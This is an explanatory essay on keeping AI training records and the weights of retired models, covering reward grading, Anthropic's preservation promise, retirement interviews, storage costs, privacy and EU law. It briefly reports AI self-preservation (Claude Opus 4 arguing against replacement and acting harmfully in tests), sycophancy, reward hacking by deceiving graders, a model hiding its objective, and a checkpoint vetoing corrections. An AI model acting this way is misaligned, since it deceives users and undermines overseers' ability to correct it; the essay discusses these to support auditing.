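Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. If the grader scores them 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, so the model becomes more honest. If the grader reversed the scores, training on the same prompt and answers would make the model more flattering.

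Ai2 used several graders for Olmo 3. One program compared mathematical answers with a reference solution, another ran the model's code against tests, and others checked whether an answer followed instructions such as a length limit. For general conversation, another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored each answer between 0 and 1, with no reference answer for open-ended questions.

Qwen3 32B's weights and the instructions Ai2 gave it therefore determined what counted as a good answer to an open-ended question. Ai2 published the instructions, and the model is available to download. If a company used a private grader and later deleted it, nobody could recalculate the scores or find out what else the grader would have rewarded.

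To repeat the training of an agent that learned by using a computer, someone would also need its environment, including the same programs and a copy of any websites it visited. An investigator with access to that environment might find that a fault in it had rewarded cheating, which they could not learn from the written task alone.

The sampled answers show what the model did to earn its rewards. Ai2's program discarded any group of answers that all received the same score, because their advantages were all zero and the model could learn nothing from them. So you can't tell from the list of prompts alone which ones changed the model.

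Keeping the answers a model gives during reinforcement learning would take little space. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning dataset has about 105,000 prompts, and the model's answers averaged about 14,600 tokens at one point in development. Eight answers to every prompt would come to roughly 12 billion tokens, or 49 gigabytes, which is less than one copy of the final weights. If a developer also kept the scores, an investigator could search for the first answer that earned a reward for deceiving the grader, even if the grader no longer existed.

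## What developers keep when a model is retired

A developer that retires a model stops running it for customers. It may then store the weights or delete them, and customers would notice no difference. Anthropic has publicly promised to keep the weights of its retired models, but it has made no such promise about the rest of the training record.

### Anthropic's promise

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public and every model it puts to "significant internal use" in future. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small, cheap first step that would let it make old models available again.

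Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving model weights. Some users are attached to a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values, and behaved harmfully when it had no other way to object. The most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. People can reject this last reason and still support the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, who dismisses the idea that a model cares about its retirement but is "100% in favor of archiving model weights".

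The announcement does not mention training data, earlier checkpoints, reward signals or users' conversations. Anthropic may store some of these anyway. If it kept only what it promised, a future investigator would have little evidence of how a retired model acquired its goals.

The promise also leaves some models out. It covers a model that is never publicly released only if the model gets "significant" internal use, which Anthropic did not define. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, which makes the missing definition more important. Experimental models, such as the one Marks and colleagues trained to hide its objective, may not qualify.

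Mowshowitz points out another weakness, which is that the promise ends if Anthropic shuts down. He suggests that the company could arrange for someone else to take over the weights. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeated the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have.

### Interviews with retiring models

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

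Some people who had talked with Sonnet 3.6 elsewhere doubted that it was so calm, and one suggested using interviewers from outside the company. Mowshowitz agrees that the setting affects the answers, but doubts that the model's more emotional conversations with enthusiasts show its "real" preferences any better.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models object to retirement more strongly than newer ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. The difference may also come from training, since Anthropic says it tries to train models to view retirement more positively. That training might change what a model wants or only what it says, and an interview transcript could read the same either way. If the developer keeps the weights, later investigators could repeat the interview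 in many different settings.

### Retirements since the promise

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes two special arrangements. Paying subscribers can still use the model, and others can request access through the API, which lets software send it requests. The company also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because it had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

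Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because each old model it keeps available adds to its running costs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists later retirements, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 in November. Requests to a retired model fail, though the company hopes to make past models public again someday.

Stored weights are therefore of little use to outside researchers for now. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Marks and colleagues started from, was retired in February 2026, so only people with access to Anthropic's files can still compare it with the version that hid its objective. Outsiders also have less control over the models they can reach, because Anthropic doesn't let customers set the temperature of its newer ones.

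### OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, according to LatestLY. *When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies* reports that Altman later said OpenAI might one day share a copy as a "museum artifact". Neither statement sets a general rule for retired models.

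GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but those users cared a great deal about it. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast with Altman that month, the host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving. OpenAI's announcement did not mention what would happen to the weights. They still existed after the model left ChatGPT, since it remained available through the API at first, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

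The name "GPT-4o" also covers more than one set of weights. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of April 2025 within a week, and an archive of only the final version would lack the one investigators would most want to examine. The blog post *AI Model History Is Being Lost* warns that companies across the industry may keep at most the finished version of each model.

In a *Proposal* on a Google forum, an independent developer asked the company to release Gemini 2.5's weights for research when it retired the model. Google may well store such weights privately, but outsiders cannot rely on that without a public commitment. When Anthropic made its promise, Mowshowitz had seen nothing comparable from another leading developer.

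Anyone can keep a copy of a model with published weights, such as Olmo 3, so its survival doesn't depend on the developer's promise to preserve it. But the developer also can no longer destroy every copy.

### A fuller record

Two years before Anthropic's announcement, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman proposed a much more complete archive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they tentatively suggest that developers of the most advanced AI systems should store enough information to reconstruct them. Their main reason is that people might later want to revive these systems and give them better lives, but they add that the records could also help historians, researchers and AI safety.

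Ideally, a developer would save the complete state of every running copy at every step, which they think would probably cost too much. They propose three cheaper options, in order of preference:

1. Save the full state of each copy when it stops running.
2. Save enough to recompute that final state exactly, such as the pretrained model, training data, random seeds and any user keystrokes that affected the run.
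3. Save as much as possible, so that someone could at least make a very close replica.

For a chatbot, the first option takes less storage than it might seem, because millions of conversations use the same weights. A developer can store the weights once, then store each conversation with its instructions, its settings and a note of which model produced it. The second option is difficult because rounding can make a repeated training run drift away from the original. Anthropic's promise alone would let an investigator restore a model as it was before any conversation began, but not the state it reached in a particular one.

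Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a reasonable storage budget might be about 0.1% of what it costs to run the AI. For a model that cost $1 billion to run, that would be $1 million. Storing a few terabytes of weights and software on ordinary cloud services costs a few hundred dollars a year, or roughly $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. Most of the budget would be left for checkpoints, training data and conversations.

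They also suggest letting an old checkpoint, an earlier saved state of a digital mind, approve or veto later changes to that mind. This could reveal changes that the original would have rejected. But a checkpoint that already had a harmful goal might veto the correction, so its approval can't be the only test.

### Storing conversations

*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues that developers should save as many conversations as they can. It gives the example of a company that sells identical household robots, each of which then learns about its own home and owner. Keeping one unused robot from the factory would not preserve the others. Similarly, a copy of the weights does not contain what happened in any conversation.

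Conversations take up little space. At six bytes a word, a million conversations of 5,000 words each would fill 30 gigabytes, less than half the size of the larger Olmo 3 model's weights. In *Model weight preservation* (2026), Bradford Saad doubts that saving conversations would achieve much for the AI itself, because far more of a model's psychology lies in its weights than in its conversations.

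That seems right for a model's general character, but not always for the goal it is pursuing. The investment agents that kept pursuing an old goal are a counterexample.

The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and mention relatives who never consented. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* acknowledges that some users delete their chats and that some businesses run models through the API or on private systems. European data protection law also restricts how long a company may keep personal data and often lets people have it erased. Even with names removed, a long conversation about someone's job and health may still identify them.

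A comment below the essay suggests asking users to opt in to having their conversations kept. These conversations would be useful for studying ordinary behaviour, but people whose conversations went badly might be less likely to opt in. Developers could also keep the full record of any serious incident under restricted access. For other conversations, they could keep only the operator's instructions and the versions of the model and software, which usually contain much less about the user.

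### Survival and the recovery of values

Saad welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent but argues that storing weights may not help any AI survive. Saad first asks who would survive. If a model has interests that matter morally, they might belong to the model in the abstract, to a copy running on a particular machine, or to a single conversation, which may pass through several machines.

The first possibility is that they belong to the abstract model, which exists as long as at least one copy does. Saad compares this with preserving a person's DNA and later using it to create happy people with the same genes. None of them would be the original person, so their happiness could not compensate that person for earlier suffering. The comparison is imperfect because weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA does not encode a person's. Saad replies that even if someone in a distant galaxy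 had your DNA and your psychology, that person's survival would not be yours.

If the interests belong to a copy on a particular machine, storing a file elsewhere does not save that copy. Keeping every such machine would be very expensive. Saad asked three AI models to estimate the costs. Their estimates were below $100 a year for storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between a million and a hundred million times as much for keeping all its hardware. If the interests belong to a conversation that used ten machines, it's doubtful that keeping one of them would preserve the conversation.

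To get round this, Saad considers the view that an AI survives through any later copy that it causes to share most of its psychology. The original copy would then survive through its descendants, but a copy on another branch would survive only if its own branch continued. Saad therefore suggests preserving the hardware that held the first copy, because that hardware might count as part of every branch. Storing a file does not settle these disputed questions about personal identity.

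Recovering a mind's values is easier than ensuring its survival, because it requires only the same dispositions, not the same individual. The person in the distant galaxy has your psychology, and therefore your values, even if that person isn't you. Likewise, an investigator could study a model's goals by running an exact copy of its weights with the same deployment state, even if the original had ceased to exist. Saad's argument weakens the case for storing weights for the AI's benefit, but not the case for storing them as evidence of its values.

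Respecting a model's preferences could conflict with keeping its values recoverable. Saad reports that, when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred to have their weights modified rather than preserved exactly. A developer who respected that preference would still need an unmodified copy to know what the model's values had been.

### Weights that are too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation* (2025), Olle Häggström accepts that there is a considerable case for Anthropic's policy of preserving model weights, but objects that the company might later have to destroy them. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after releasing it. If they found that a model could design biological weapons or improve itself, storing its weights would create the risk that someone might steal them or an AI might copy them out. Häggström thinks this is plausible enough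 that Anthropic shouldn't have made its promise.

Häggström also rejects one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping weights. He argues that if a company keeps them because it fears how a model would react to their deletion, it should not have developed and deployed that model.

Saad finds the security concern fairly compelling and thinks a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. The original commitment had no exceptions, but the 2026 constitution allows them in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

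As a compromise, a reader of Häggström's post suggests that the company move the weights to a secure site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them after a fixed period. The company could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among five institutions, so that unlocking them would require any three of the five. If three institutions destroyed their shares of the key, nobody could ever run the model again.

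If the danger still justified deletion, other records could support part of an audit.

| Record kept after deleting the weights | What an auditor could still learn | What danger would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, instructions and tool results | What the model read and did | Some may contain dangerous instructions |
| Saved activations and results of earlier audits | Evidence of the goals behind particular actions | Probably little, though nobody could run new tests |
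| A checkpoint from before the dangerous training | Which dispositions the model already had | Further training might restore the dangerous ability |
| The complete training record | Which data and rewards may have produced the goal | Someone with enough computing power could build a similar model |

The most informative records are also the riskiest to keep. Deleting the weights but keeping the complete training recipe would delay a well-funded thief, not stop one. Before deleting anything, the company should let independent auditors examine the model, because they won't be able to afterward.

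### Proving that a file still exists

Outsiders can't see whether a company has kept its promise. A cryptographic method called proof of retrievability would let them check, without receiving a copy, that the company still holds a file.

The developer divides the file into blocks and adds enough redundancy that anyone could rebuild the file from, say, any 90% of the blocks. It then computes a short fingerprint of all the blocks and publishes it with the date. Changing any block would change the fingerprint.

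Every month, a checker picks some blocks at random. The developer must not be able to predict the choice, or it could keep those blocks and delete the rest. The developer uses the chosen blocks to calculate a short proof, which anyone can test against the published fingerprint. In the simplest version, the developer reveals the chosen blocks, but more elaborate versions keep their contents secret.

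The company could lose up to 10% of the blocks and still recover everything, so the check has to catch only larger losses. If more than 10% are missing and the checker picks 44 at random, the chance that all 44 are still there is less than

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01.

A company that had lost the file would therefore fail a single check at least 99% of the time.

Passing the check shows only that the company holds the file that matches the fingerprint. A company could pass by registering a file full of zeros and keeping it for decades. It could also hold the right weights but have lost the decryption key or lack the software to run them. An independent auditor would have to load the registered file, run it, and confirm that it is the model customers are using.

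The best time to check that the saved file matches the public model is the day of release, when the auditor can inspect the company's servers and give both versions the same prompts. A few matching answers would not be enough, because a compressed copy gives the same answers as the original to most prompts. The auditor should compare the two versions' scores for possible next tokens across many prompts. Once the model has been retired, the auditor would have to rely on prompts and answers that users had saved.

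### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and removed them from its own platforms in June 2026, so it may never have had to document them under this law.

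The documentation must describe the model's architecture and number of weights, how the developer trained it, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe their safety tests. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see all this, but the public gets only a summary of the training data. Small open-source models are largely exempt.

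The period for keeping these records starts at a model's release, not its retirement. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years and information about serious incidents for at least five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

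The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator reconstruct the deployment state, but six months may be too short if nobody notices the harm for a year. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until as late as December 2027.

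California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents. Developers who remove sensitive passages from the public version must keep the full text for five years.

None of these laws requires a developer to keep a retired model's weights or the training data itself, and the documentation can't replace either. If a developer trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the two versions could have almost identical documentation and still make different choices. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but that power is of little use if the developer has already deleted the weights.

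A lawsuit can create a duty to keep more. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output, including conversations users had deleted, and the order remained in force until September. A court might similarly order a company to keep a model's weights, but only if someone sued before the company deleted them.
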